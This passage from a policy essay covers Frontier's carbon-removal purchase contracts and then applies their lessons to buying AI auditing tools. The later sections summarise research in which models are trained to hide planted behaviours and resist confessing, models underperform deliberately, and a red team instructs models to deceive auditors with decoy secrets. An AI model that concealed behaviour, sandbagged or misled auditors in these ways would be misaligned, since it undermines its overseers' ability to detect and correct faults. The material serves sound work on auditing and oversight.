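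Early suppliers get a prepurchase, usually a single payment of $500,000 for tons they will deliver later. Buyers lose the money if the technology fails, so a prepurchase works much like a research grant. Some of the first prepurchases also had a pull element. In June 2022, according to Frontier's list of announcements, *Writing*, Stripe agreed to pay six companies $2.4 million, plus another $5.4 million if they reached technical milestones. Most of the fund goes to offtake agreements with suppliers ready to build at commercial scale, and under these agreements buyers pay only on delivery.

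### One supplier's path: NULIFE

NULIFE GreenTech, a Canadian company, heats waste such as oat hulls, sewage sludge and restaurant grease under pressure until most of the carbon turns into a thick oil, then injects the oil into salt caverns more than a kilometre underground. In September 2024, it and eight other companies shared a $4.5 million round of prepurchases.

Fifteen months later, Frontier (2025) announced an offtake agreement under which its buyers will pay NULIFE $44.2 million for 122,000 tons between 2026 and 2030. That comes to $362 a ton, including measurement and verification (Frontier, *NULIFE*). If NULIFE delivers only half the tons, it will receive roughly half the money.

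The prepurchase gave the buyers limited evidence. NULIFE had delivered more than half of that first order when the buyers signed the larger contract. Vaulted Deep, another waste-burying company, had delivered its entire prepurchase of 1,666 tons before it won a contract for 152,480, according to PR Newswire's *Frontier buyers sign $58.3M offtakes with Vaulted Deep* (2024). Both contracts were much larger than the prepurchases. NULIFE now has to average 24,400 tons a year, slightly more than all of Frontier's suppliers together delivered in 2025.

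The $362 is an average, because Frontier's contracts can set a different price for each year. In its first offtake agreement, with Charm Industrial, Frontier agreed to a price that falls by at least 37% between 2024 and 2030. Revenue from the early tons helps pay for a plant that should make later tons cheaper.

### The offtake template

Frontier published its standard contract in August 2024 so that other buyers could copy it. Its early contracts had become too complicated, and having one lawyer rewrite them cut negotiations from six months to two, according to Trellis' *Here’s the contract Stripe, Shopify, Meta and Alphabet use for carbon removal* (2024). The current version is Frontier's *Offtake agreement template* (2025).

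Buyers pay the price agreed for that year, multiplied by the tons delivered. They can't bargain the price down after the supplier has built its plant, which protects the supplier from the hold-up problem. The price adjusts automatically in one case, when the supplier agrees to sell the same year's tons to someone else for less. Frontier's buyers then get the lower price too, unless the other customer is buying much more. Some versions of the contract drop this clause once the supplier has raised the money to build.

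The clause stops Frontier's buyers from overpaying, but it also discourages suppliers from finding new customers, even though Frontier wants more companies to start buying. Suppose a supplier owes Frontier's buyers 10,000 tons a year at $360 a ton, and a small customer offers $300 a ton for 1,000 tons. The sale would bring in $300,000 but cost the supplier $600,000 on the Frontier contract, so the supplier would refuse.

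Quantities are more flexible. Suppose a project plans to remove 10,000 tons in a year and Frontier's buyers have contracted for 4,000 of them, or 40%. If the project removes only 6,000 tons, the buyers receive and pay for 40% of that, or 2,400 tons. The supplier must explain the shortfall but owes nothing for it. It may not sell the buyers' share to a higher bidder, and if it does, it must find acceptable replacements or hand over the proceeds. If the project removes more than planned, the buyers can choose whether to take their share of the surplus.

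Before deliveries start, the supplier needs a final measurement protocol, a registry's approval of the project, and an independent expert's confirmation that the yearly targets are technically feasible. Larger projects may also have engineering milestones. Latitude Media reported that Arbor, which plans to generate electricity from waste wood and bury the carbon dioxide, must meet performance targets before its Louisiana plant opens in 2028. A supplier that misses its start date gets one automatic extension of up to six months if it gives a written reason. Any further delay needs the buyer's consent.

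Buyers can end the contract only for specific reasons, such as a late start, bankruptcy, a serious breach that the supplier fails to correct within 30 days, or a sale of the company to an oil producer. They can also leave if deliveries fall below an agreed minimum, typically a percentage of the total within the first two years. For 18 months afterwards, the supplier must offer them their share of any tons it wants to sell from that project. Buyers cannot leave because their strategy changes or a competitor is cheaper. Hannah Bebbington, who negotiates these deals for Frontier, told Latitude Media that buyers must not be able to "wriggle out of the agreement", because banks will lend against the contract only if the income is secure.

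The template is less firm about what a buyer owes if it breaks the contract early. Once the plant is running, the buyer could be liable for everything it has not yet paid. Before that, the suggested limit is $100,000 for any breach other than a missed payment, although the parties can negotiate the figure. The supplier is spending heavily on construction during this period, so the limit could leave it exposed when it most needs protection. The limit doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, so arbitrators might decide that it doesn't protect a buyer who simply walked away, but a supplier would probably prefer not to depend on that.

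### Why suppliers pay no damages for falling short

Frontier is more lenient than buyers in most industries, where a supplier that promises 4,000 units and delivers 2,400 has to compensate the buyer. In Latitude Media's *What to know about Frontier’s carbon removal offtake template* (2024), Bebbington explains that some carbon-removal technologies will inevitably fail, and that the threat of enormous penalties would keep entrepreneurs and investors away. Frontier also doesn't require suppliers to put up collateral or to cover a shortfall with tons bought elsewhere, since there is hardly anywhere to buy them.

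The first section's example supports this. The start-up had an even chance of success and needed a promise of $140 million to break even. If the contract also made it pay $20 million for failing, it would need a promise of $160 million. The buyer would pay $20 million more if the product worked and recover $20 million if it didn't, so at even odds the buyer would be no better off on average. In practice the buyer would do worse, because a start-up that has just failed rarely has $20 million.

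Payment on delivery already puts the cost of failure on the supplier. Damages would also give the supplier a reason to forecast honestly. A company that owes nothing for missing its targets may promise too much, and the buyers meanwhile reserve part of their budget for tons that may never come. Frontier relies on its vetting and on the independent expert to catch inflated forecasts.

Other contracts treat suppliers more strictly. CDR.fyi, which tracks the carbon-removal market, provides a template in its *Open Standard Carbon Removal Offtake Agreement (OSCAR) Guidebook* (2025). Under that template, a supplier that can't make up a shortfall must provide equivalent credits or pay the extra cost of buying them at the market price. The guidebook acknowledges that this design favours buyers. In *Standardized CROAs* (2025), written for an American government laboratory, Jena and Greenfogel compared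 several templates and found no settled practice. One template treats a shortfall as a default only for fraud, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Bebbington expects Frontier's own terms to become stricter as the market grows, particularly if governments start to penalise companies whose carbon removal arrives late.

### Measuring removal in open systems

A direct air capture plant is a closed system, so the operator can meter the carbon dioxide that goes into the ground and subtract the emissions from running the plant. Carbon removal is harder to measure on a farm covered in crushed rock, which is an open system. The rock dissolves at a rate that depends on the soil and the weather, and some of the effect may be lost as water carries the dissolved minerals away. Soil samples measure only part of this process, and the rest has to be modeled.

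Carbon removal is even harder to measure at sea. Planetary, a Canadian company, adds alkaline minerals to the cooling water that a coastal power plant discharges. This lets the sea absorb more carbon dioxide, but the absorption happens gradually over a wide area, where it can't be metered. Planetary dissolves the minerals before releasing them so that it knows when and where they take effect, then estimates the removal with sensors and computer models. Frontier (2025) announced a $31.3 million contract with Planetary and said the company had made a binding commitment to share its data.

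Frontier had to decide early on how to pay for carbon removal it could only estimate. *Quantifying delivered carbon removal as a buyer of early technologies* (Klitzke, Hausfather and Ransohoff, 2022) describes its approach, which grades each method from 1 to 5 by how confidently the result can be measured. A method at level 1 is better suited to a research grant than a purchase. Large contracts become reasonable from about level 3, and methods below that get a small prepurchase, mainly to produce data.

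They then apply an uncertainty discount. If a supplier's best estimate is that it removed N tons and the discount is d, the buyer counts only N(1 − d) tons as delivered, which raises the price per counted ton to the original price divided by (1 − d). In their hypothetical example, two suppliers each offer 100 tons.

| | Direct air capture | Rock weathering |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted price per ton | $800 | $250 |
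| Uncertainty discount | 5% | 34% |
| Tons counted as delivered | 95 | 66 |
| Price per counted ton | $842 | $379 |
| Of which measurement | $21 | $61 |

Rock weathering is still much cheaper after the discount. The supplier has a clear reason to measure better, because halving its discount to 17% would lower the price per counted ton to $301. Klitzke and colleagues also suggest milestone payments for suppliers that improve measuring methods for everyone.

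Frontier's real contracts show a similar difference in price. It pays $272 a ton to Planetary, $300 to Terradot, which spreads rock on fields in Brazil, and $651 to Phlair, a direct air capture company. A buyer who insisted on certainty would pay about twice as much and rule out some of the methods with the greatest potential. Klitzke and colleagues argue that removing 10,000 tons with 60% confidence is better for the climate than removing 1,000 tons with 90% confidence.

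That argument holds if the errors are independent, so that overestimates in one project offset underestimates in another. It is weaker if every ocean project uses similar models that share a mistake, because all the estimates would then be too high. Buying from more suppliers wouldn't help, and a discount could allow for the mistake only if somebody had thought of that possibility.

Specialists disagree about whether the science is ready for large purchases. Three months after the Planetary contract, CDR.fyi's guidebook listed ocean alkalinity among the methods that still need fundamental research, citing open questions about its effectiveness and environmental effects. Frontier concedes that the method won't reach a very large scale without trustworthy ocean models, but argues that real projects are the quickest way to get the data. Jena and Greenfogel say the contracts they reviewed could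 define measurement and verification more robustly.

### Registries, and who pays the verifier

In 2022 Frontier had to check deliveries case by case. Klitzke and colleagues asked suppliers to estimate each source of uncertainty. They admitted that this was a laborious stopgap and hoped that independent organisations would take over. In 2024 Frontier worked with scientists at a non-profit on measurement requirements for marine projects. Carbon registries, which approve projects and issue a credit for each verified ton, developed their own protocols. One registry, Isometric, verified NULIFE's first deliveries. By June 2026 registries had verified tons from every major method, including rock weathering and ocean alkalinity.

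The purchases probably helped bring this about, since registries need customers and protocols need to be tested on real projects. But verification then became a bottleneck. In a letter to its buyers, Frontier (2026) named registry delays as one reason deliveries were late in 2025.

Under the template, the registry hires the verifier and the buyer covers the cost, up to a yearly limit. The buyer owes the fee however many tons the verifier approves, so the fee doesn't depend on a favourable result. The supplier pays for any extra work caused by its own misleading information. But the supplier chooses and pays the independent expert, subject to the buyer's approval. This expert is usually an engineer who confirms that the plant can do what the supplier promised. The template requires that the expert have no other business with the supplier, but the fee alone may give the expert enough reason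 to avoid an answer the supplier won't like.

Having the buyer pay the verifier doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Frontier's members buy carbon removal partly so that they can report it, and a strict verifier would leave them with fewer tons to report. A registry attracts more projects if its rules are easy to meet. CDR.fyi's guidebook recommends that protocols include safeguards against verifiers' conflicts of interest. It also notes that the same organisation often both defines credits and runs the registry that tracks them. Gavi avoided much of this because WHO reviewed vaccines for many other purposes and didn't depend on the AMC for work.

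The rules can also change during a contract. A registry can recommend a stricter protocol and, if Frontier approves it, the supplier must comply at its own expense, though the change doesn't affect tons already delivered or work already completed. Gavi's suppliers, by contrast, knew that nobody could make the vaccine profile stricter. Frontier's arrangement suits a young science, in which the first protocol will almost certainly contain errors, but the supplier can't predict the cost of later changes when it agrees to the price.

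### When stored carbon escapes

A buyer that pays in 2027 for 1,000 years of storage can't wait to see whether the carbon stays stored, so the template deals with reversal through a warranty. The supplier must replace a ton or refund its price if the ton turns out to be invalid, or if carbon dioxide escapes because the supplier broke the protocol or another term of the contract.

The warranty offers no refund if the supplier followed every rule and the carbon escaped anyway. The buyer has to rely on whatever plan for reversals the protocol contains. A refund is also worth little if the supplier has closed down by the time of the leak, which is quite likely over several decades, let alone ten centuries. Frontier's template has no holdback, so the supplier receives the full price on delivery. The buyers' main protection is choosing methods from which carbon is unlikely to escape.

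Buyers and sellers can share this risk in other ways. One template that Jena and Greenfogel reviewed requires the seller to keep a reserve of credits throughout the storage period to replace any losses. Another has a contractor monitor the site and gives the buyer different remedies for avoidable and unavoidable leaks. Insurers have begun to offer cover, but it may be expensive or limited, according to CDR.fyi's guidebook.

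### Deliveries so far

Seven of Frontier's suppliers delivered about 23,000 tons in 2025, roughly twice as much as in 2024 and about 1.4% of the 1.6 million tons then under contract. By October 2026, according to Frontier's *Progress*, total deliveries had reached 91,837 of 1.84 million contracted tons, or 5%. Suppliers had delivered more than two thirds of that total since November 2025.

The 5% figure is low partly because many contracts aren't due to deliver until 2028 or later, but many suppliers have also been late or fallen short. In its letter, Frontier mentions equipment that performed worse at larger scale and long waits for underground storage, as well as the delays at registries. Frontier had expected this, and Bebbington told Latitude Media there would be "some real failure stories". The contracts have limited the cost of such failures. Frontier's buyers have committed $679 million,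 an average of $370 a ton. At that price, the tons delivered so far are worth only about $34 million, so apart from prepurchases, the buyers still have most of their money.

Construction is more encouraging. In 2025 Frontier's suppliers began building plants and other projects that could remove 1.4 million tons a year, more than twice the capacity started in 2024. Nobody yet knows how much of this capacity will work as planned, or who will buy the tons that Frontier's members haven't contracted for.

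It is difficult to tell how much of the industry's growth Frontier caused because, as with the pneumococcal vaccine, there is no comparable industry that went without a commitment. Hundreds of companies now work on carbon removal, and more than 350 other corporate buyers have bought almost 4 million tons between them since 2022. In its letter for 2024, Frontier reported that its buyers had been the first customers for 26 of the 33 companies with prepurchases. This suggests that Frontier was early, but some of those companies might have found another first customer. Microsoft has bought far more carbon removal than Frontier's members, so Frontier was never the only source of demand.

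### The 2026 Growth AMC

In June 2026 Frontier announced another $915 million, which brought the total to $1.8 billion. Anthropic joined as a buyer, so at least one leading AI company now has experience with this kind of commitment.

Frontier calls the new money a Growth AMC and plans to make only 10 to 15 large bets with it, under contracts of eight to ten years that can run until 2040. It may buy a large share of a company's output, enough for investors to approve a full-scale plant. Some money will still go to prepurchases and research grants for new ideas. The portfolio is narrower than before partly because Frontier has learned which methods look promising. It now estimates that direct air capture will cost $200 to $300 a ton even at very large scale, well above its original target of $100, while several other methods might come close to that target.

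Every large deal must also have a credible path to policy-backed demand, such as a carbon market, an industrial regulation or direct government purchases. Frontier estimates that carbon removal on the scale the climate needs would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, more than voluntary buyers will ever spend. Without another customer, a plant could fail as soon as its Frontier contract ended. Progress toward such demand has disappointed Frontier. Bebbington said in Latitude Media's *Is Frontier succeeding in creating demand for carbon removal* that new buyers and compliance rules had come more slowly than the technology.

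The new requirement makes the commitment more useful if governments act, but riskier if they don't. Frontier now has to predict legislation as well as engineering, and it will favour countries that have already passed laws over those where a project might be cheapest. Because its contracts will be fewer and larger, a single failure will also remove a larger share of the tons it expects.

### Lessons for buying AI safety tools

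Frontier's experience suggests that a buyer can start before there is an agreed way to measure the product, if its first purchases are small. A fund for AI safety tools could make prepurchases from several interpretability start-ups, pay extra for better tests as well as better tools, and reserve large contracts for suppliers whose tools had already helped auditors. It could also pay only on verified delivery and charge no damages, since few of these start-ups could afford them.

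A Frontier-style commitment for AI safety tools would probably not save much skilled labour, which was its main attraction in the Effective Altruism Forum proposal. Frontier avoids choosing one technology in advance, but it still investigates every company it buys from. Financing might also be harder. Frontier's template lets a lender take over a failing project along with its contract, which is useful when the project is a plant with a storage site. This might be less useful with a software start-up, because its main assets are its code and its staff, who can leave.

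The difference between closed and open systems has a rough counterpart in auditing. In an auditing game, testers can count how often a tool finds the behaviour they planted, but nobody knows how many hidden faults a model in real use contains. Chemistry limits how much carbon dioxide a ton of rock can absorb, so even a poor estimate of removal has an upper bound. The number of faults an auditor has missed has no such bound, so an uncertainty discount would be hard to set.

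A deeper problem is that AI safety has no standard unit like the ton of carbon dioxide removed. Because all its suppliers sell that unit, Frontier can compare a machine in one country with a rock-spreading project in another, add up their results, and pay for 60% of an order when a supplier delivers 60%. But an auditing tool that finds 60% of hidden faults may be worth far less than 60% of the price of one that finds them all, if it misses the dangerous ones. A buyer also cannot add together the results of two tools that find the same faults.

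A buyer could instead count something like the number of models audited, but paying for that alone would be like paying a carbon company for the rock it spreads rather than the carbon it removes. The contract would first need to set a minimum standard for the tool, as the vaccine profile did for vaccines, and could then pay for each audit that used a tool meeting that standard.

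## Buying an interpretability tool for auditing models

Before a buyer can pay for each audit that uses a qualifying tool, someone has to test which tools qualify. The best test available is the auditing game, in which testers plant a behaviour in a model and investigators try to find it. Because the testers know what they planted, they can measure a tool's uplift, which is how much more often investigators find the behaviour with the tool than without it.

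People played the first auditing games. In one 2025 game, three of four teams discovered that a model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. But auditors are scarce, and nobody can replay a game after learning the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human players with an AI agent that starts each game afresh.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues made copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular circumstances.

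The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on sample conversations that displayed it or on invented documents that described it. They also taught the models not to confess, either with examples of evasive answers alone or with those examples plus real confessions marked as wrong. Applying the four combinations of these methods to 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then lists ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right. The researchers ran this test 16 times on every model with each of 12 tools and with ordinary chat, so each overall success rate is based on 896 attempts.

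The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with only ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool was black-box, meaning it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text, which can bring out things the model conceals when it answers as an assistant. The next best tools had the model write the user's side of a conversation (53.2%) or continue an answer the auditor had started (51.6%).

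All three used a second AI model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had the same techniques but had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A technique can produce good evidence in isolation and still not help an investigator, who may neglect it, follow its false leads or fail to see what the evidence means.

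The five white-box tools the researchers tested, which read or alter a model's internal activity, did worse. The strongest were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, and a form of steering, which adds a signal to that activity to push the model towards confessing. Each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Steering towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those instead.

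The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the test models.

| Model learned the behaviour from | Model learned to hide it from | Average effect of white-box tools | Success with the best black-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evasive answers | +6.7 points | 86.6% |
| Documents | Evasive answers and rejected confessions | −3.5 points | 82.6% |
| Conversations | Evasive answers | Within 1 point of zero | About 31%, averaged with the row below |
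| Conversations | Evasive answers and rejected confessions | −3.8 points | See the row above |

The 31% is calculated from the tool's overall average of 58.0%. So the best tool in the study was excellent on models trained from documents and unimpressive on the rest. On the hardest group, in the last row, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Averaged over all four groups, the white-box tools scored almost no higher than ordinary chat, largely because honesty steering lowered their average. The other four white-box tools averaged about 3 points above ordinary chat.

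White-box tools did make a large difference in some cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which the model showed only when discussing specific laws. On one version of this model, audits found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, though they found it in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

### Why the contract should not name a method

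Suppose a donor had promised to buy "an interpretability tool that raises an auditor's success rate by at least five points", and the verifier happened to use models from the first row of the table. The average white-box tool would have qualified. The donor would have paid for a success rate of 46.9%, although a free black-box tool achieved 86.6% on the same models.

This is another reason to specify the result and leave the method to the supplier. The contract should also define uplift as improvement over the best free method instead of over ordinary chat. Schmidt Sciences, a research philanthropy, already sets a similar condition for its interpretability grants. It wants tools that outperform methods with no access to a model's weights (its numerical parameters).

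There are still good reasons to hope for a white-box tool. Black-box methods depend on the model revealing something in its outputs, and a more capable model may reveal less. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, relied mostly on black-box methods in a lie-detection contest this summer, but doubts that anyone can solve the problem robustly without looking inside the model.

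A buyer who shares this view can choose the test models accordingly. If the verifier uses models that defeat the free black-box tools, such as those in the last row of the table, the test can show whether a white-box tool detects more. A better black-box tool could still win, and the buyer should be glad to pay for that too.

### A draft target product profile

The figures below are illustrative.

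| Property | Minimum | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Helps an auditor identify a hidden behaviour without knowing in advance what to look for | Also identifies what triggers the behaviour |
| Uplift | 15 points above the best free method, on average | 15 points on every type of test model |
| False alarms | Auditor wrongly accuses at most 10% of clean models | At most 2% |
| Model access | Can read internal activity, but runs on the developer's own computers | Needs only the access that outside auditors already have |
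| Cost per audit | $10,000, including staff time | $1,000 |
| Tester | Independent of the supplier and of any AI developer | Also uses separate teams to build the test models |

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses out of ten, so a tool could score fairly well by always suggesting the same ten common faults. An auditor whose findings might delay a product launch has to limit false alarms. Suppose 5% of the models that reach the auditor have a serious hidden problem, and the auditor catches 58% of those. Out of 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 29. At the minimum standard, a 10% false-alarm rate, it would also wrongly flag 95 clean models, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged models would have a real problem. At the preferred rate of 2%, it would wrongly flag 19, and 60% of the flagged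 models would have a real problem.

The cost ceiling prevents a supplier from increasing uplift simply by spending more, for instance by running an agent a hundred times and pooling the results. The auditors working without the tool should have the same budget, because otherwise the test would partly measure how much each side spent.

Even the text-completion tool needs more access than an ordinary chat window provides, and a white-box tool needs the model's internals, which the developer controls. A developer could refuse access after the tool is built, so the buyer should get developers to agree to access before it asks anyone to invest.

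The contract must also specify when the verifier measures the free alternative. AuditBench's agent runs on a small model, and a stronger model might find more through ordinary chat or use the tools better. If the comparison includes every free method that exists on the day of the test, the supplier bears the risk of progress anywhere in the field. If it uses success rates recorded at signing, the buyer may pay for something that auditors can do for free by the time of the test. One compromise is to fix the list of free methods at signing but run them with the same up-to-date agent that tests the tool.

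### What a pass on planted behaviour is worth

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help explain behaviour that nobody planted in the model. Such behaviour is closer than planted behaviour to the accidental faults an auditor most wants to find.

The CHIVE method first runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations. An AI investigator picks out surprising behaviour, then edits the prompt to see which edits change the behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's two inputs were called max and min, which suggested the wrong range. When the investigator renamed them a and b, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

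Each experiment shows whether a particular edit changes the behaviour, so it yields a question with a known answer. Karvonen and colleagues put 1,294 such questions about Gemma to another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude could read the conversation, and in some trials it could also use one of three tools up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. The researchers chose these tools because they had worked in earlier auditing games.

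None of the three tools measurably improved the predictions. The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They varied the number of tool calls and the amount of activity each call covered. The tools changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. The result was the same with a second target model and with two other predictors. Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for the tools but found none.

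Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviour is easier to audit because narrow training leaves something in the model that doesn't fit the conversation. For example, a word that a model has been trained to keep secret may be active inside it during a conversation that never mentions the word, and the auditor can look for that mismatch. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually part of the conversation, so it doesn't stand out. In CHIVE, the tools usually revealed both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's explanations made the connection explicit for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit mattered.

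The tools could still be useful to an auditor. The task in CHIVE is to find the cause of a behaviour that somebody has already noticed, whereas an auditor often doesn't know what to look for. Karvonen and colleagues also had to exclude steering, one of the better white-box methods in AuditBench, because altering a model's internal activity comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess. But a seller who relies on a tool's auditing-game results now has to explain why they should carry over to natural behaviour.

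Results on planted behaviour don't carry over reliably from one set of test models to another. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The success of four white-box tools still varied greatly with the training method, and no method consistently made quirks easiest to find. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards, which is probably closer to how real faults arise. They were harder still to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

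This is a serious problem for a purchase contract, because whoever chooses the training method largely decides whether the supplier gets paid. The test models may also be faulty. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that models trained to lie often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say, so a lie detector that fails on them may have had no lie to detect. On 13 models whose beliefs the researchers had checked, every detector that relied on internal activity did much worse than on models instructed to lie. A judge that read the models' written reasoning did well, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to check the beliefs. The paper concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

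A tool's success at finding behaviour planted in test models is most informative about dangers that are also planted, such as a secret loyalty that an employee or a foreign agency has trained into a model. A competent saboteur would choose the training method whose effects tools are worst at detecting, so the certificate should report the result on the hardest group of test models as well as the average. For accidental faults, a pass justifies little more than a trial on real models.

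The buyer could reflect this by paying part of the price when the tool passes and keeping the rest as a holdback until auditors had used the tool to find faults in models that people actually use, and had confirmed them by another method. The supplier's income would then depend partly on how many faults those models contained. To reduce that risk, the contract could also release the holdback if the tool showed uplift on a CHIVE-style test. Such a test costs $1 to $2 per investigation, and its answers come from rerunning the model, so neither side has to trust a judge's opinion about the cause.

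### How many test models the verifier needs

Suppose the verifier gives the tool to auditors working on one group of n models, withholds it from auditors working on a separate group of n, and allows one attempt per model. If the success rates are p₁ with the tool and p₀ without it, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / n].

AuditBench's figures of 58.0% and 35.5% can serve as example results for the tool and the free alternative. With 56 models in each group, the margin of error is 18 points, so the measured uplift of 22.5 points could reflect a true uplift of about 4 to 41 points. The test would show that the tool probably helps, but not that it meets a 15-point minimum.

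Showing that requires shrinking the margin to 7.5 points, which takes about 323 models per group, or 646 in all. Even then, if the true uplift is 22.5 points, about half of all such tests will by chance measure less than that, and the tool will fail. A supplier with a good tool would face the same even odds as the start-up in the first section, and would want a higher price for the same reason. Raising the chance of passing to 80% takes about 660 models per group.

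Pairing makes the test much cheaper. The verifier runs the audit on every model twice, once with the tool and once without, using a fresh investigator each time. This halves the number of models straight away. It also removes much of the noise that comes from some models being harder than others. Let a be the share of models on which only the auditor with the tool succeeds, and b the share on which only the auditor without it succeeds. The margin becomes

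1.96 × √[(a + b − (a − b)²) / n].

Suppose the tool turns failure into success on 27.5% of models and success into failure on 5%. The uplift is still 22.5 points, but 188 models are enough. Repeated attempts on each model reduce the number needed further, because they average out the auditor's luck. The remaining variation is in how much the tool helps on different models. The last row below assumes that this has a standard deviation of 30 points.

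| Design | Models needed for a margin of 7.5 points |
|---|---|
| Separate groups, one attempt per model | 646 |
| Paired, results with and without the tool unrelated | 323 |
| Paired, tool rescues 27.5% and distracts on 5% | 188 |
| Paired, 16 attempts per model each way | 82 |

For an 80% chance of passing, each of these numbers roughly doubles.

AuditBench already uses paired, repeated tests, so its margin of error is smaller than 18 points. Under the last row's assumptions, it would be about 9. But the 56 models share 14 behaviours, and if a tool helped equally on all four versions of each behaviour, the margin would be about 16. A verifier who wants more precision would therefore gain more from adding new behaviours than from adding more versions of the existing ones.

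The test also needs clean models to measure false alarms. If the auditor wrongly accuses no more than 4 out of 100 clean models, the verifier can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 10%. With only 29 clean models, even one false alarm would be too many to support that conclusion.

All this is affordable compared with a commitment worth tens of millions of dollars. In the lie-detection contest that EleutherAI entered, each team that built test data could earn up to $25,000, plus $2,000 for computing. At that rate, nine teams would cost $243,000, and if each built ten models, the verifier would have enough for the last row of the table. This is only a rough guide, because the contest teams had a somewhat different task.

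### Keeping the test honest

Sheshadri and colleagues published the AuditBench models and training data, which makes the benchmark useful for practice but unsuitable for deciding who gets paid. A supplier could tune a tool to recognise only the benchmark's 14 behaviours. Developers also tend to fit tools to the tests they have, even when they don't intend to cheat. The AuditBench team refined its own tools on 12 of the 56 models, and the results appear to include those 12.

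The organisers of the lie-detection contest separated the people who built the test from the people who built the tools. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* explains that this blinded design is meant to make toolmakers reveal deceptive behaviour they don't know about in advance. According to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), the contest's official page, nine independent red teams produced the datasets. The competing blue teams submitted their code, and the organisers ran it on data the teams had never seen.

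The red teams had their own small pull contract. Cadenza Labs' call for proposals, *Red Team*, offered $10,000 at the start and another $15,000 for a dataset that met a jointly agreed specification. The teams had to keep their data private until the contest ended.

EleutherAI's account suggests that the hidden data mattered a lot. The organisers provided a public leaderboard based on two validation sets, and teams could submit a new detector every 30 minutes for most of the contest. One set was so easy that a simple black-box baseline scored 0.961 AUROC on it from the start, but the same baseline did little better than chance on the other. As the leading scores approached the ceiling, EleutherAI found that detectors with nearly equal leaderboard scores could behave very differently on new kinds of lies. Each of its five simple white-box detectors gave lies lower suspicion scores than honest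 answers on at least one unfamiliar dataset. A verifier for a purchase contract should therefore allow each supplier very few attempts at the real test.

The verifier should also run the tool itself. An early entry in the contest scored far above all the others, but it later emerged that the team had used a more powerful AI judge than the rules allowed.

A tool can do well on a test by using a shortcut, even if nobody is cheating. EleutherAI collected 120 conversations in which a model gave exactly the same reply, that it didn't know the answer. In half of them, it did know. The replies contained no clue, but three AI judges still separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by considering whether they knew the answer themselves. This works on trivia questions, but it can't detect when a model is hiding knowledge the judge lacks.

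Careless training can create shortcuts as well. In AuditBench's first version, a data error made many of the models write imaginary replies from the user. A tool could have learned to flag models with this side effect without finding what they were hiding. The researchers found the error, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. A verifier can guard against such accidents by putting the clean models through the same training process with harmless material, so that only the hidden behaviour distinguishes the two groups.

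The test should also include someone who tries to hide the behaviour, because a tool that passes without such opposition may still fail against a real saboteur. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (2026), a red team wrote instructions telling models how to deceive auditors, for instance by offering a decoy secret. The instructions made every auditing method less successful in every setting tested, and mostly left the hidden behaviour intact.

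The verifier has to replace its test models regularly because secrets leak. TrojAI, an American government programme on detecting sabotaged AI models, is a precedent. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes separate test teams that generated new sets of clean and sabotaged models for each round. After a round, the verifier could publish the old models for suppliers to practise on.

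Secret tests create a new risk for suppliers. A buyer that regretted its promise could press the verifier for harder models without anyone outside knowing, which is another form of the hold-up problem. Gavi's rule that its vaccine profile could only become less stringent doesn't help if the supplier can't see the models that make the test hard. One safeguard is for the verifier to build a large pool of models before the contract begins, publish a random sample, and draw the real test at random from the rest. The supplier could then use the sample to check the difficulty. Models for later rounds would have to follow the same recipes, or at least give the free methods a similar success rate.

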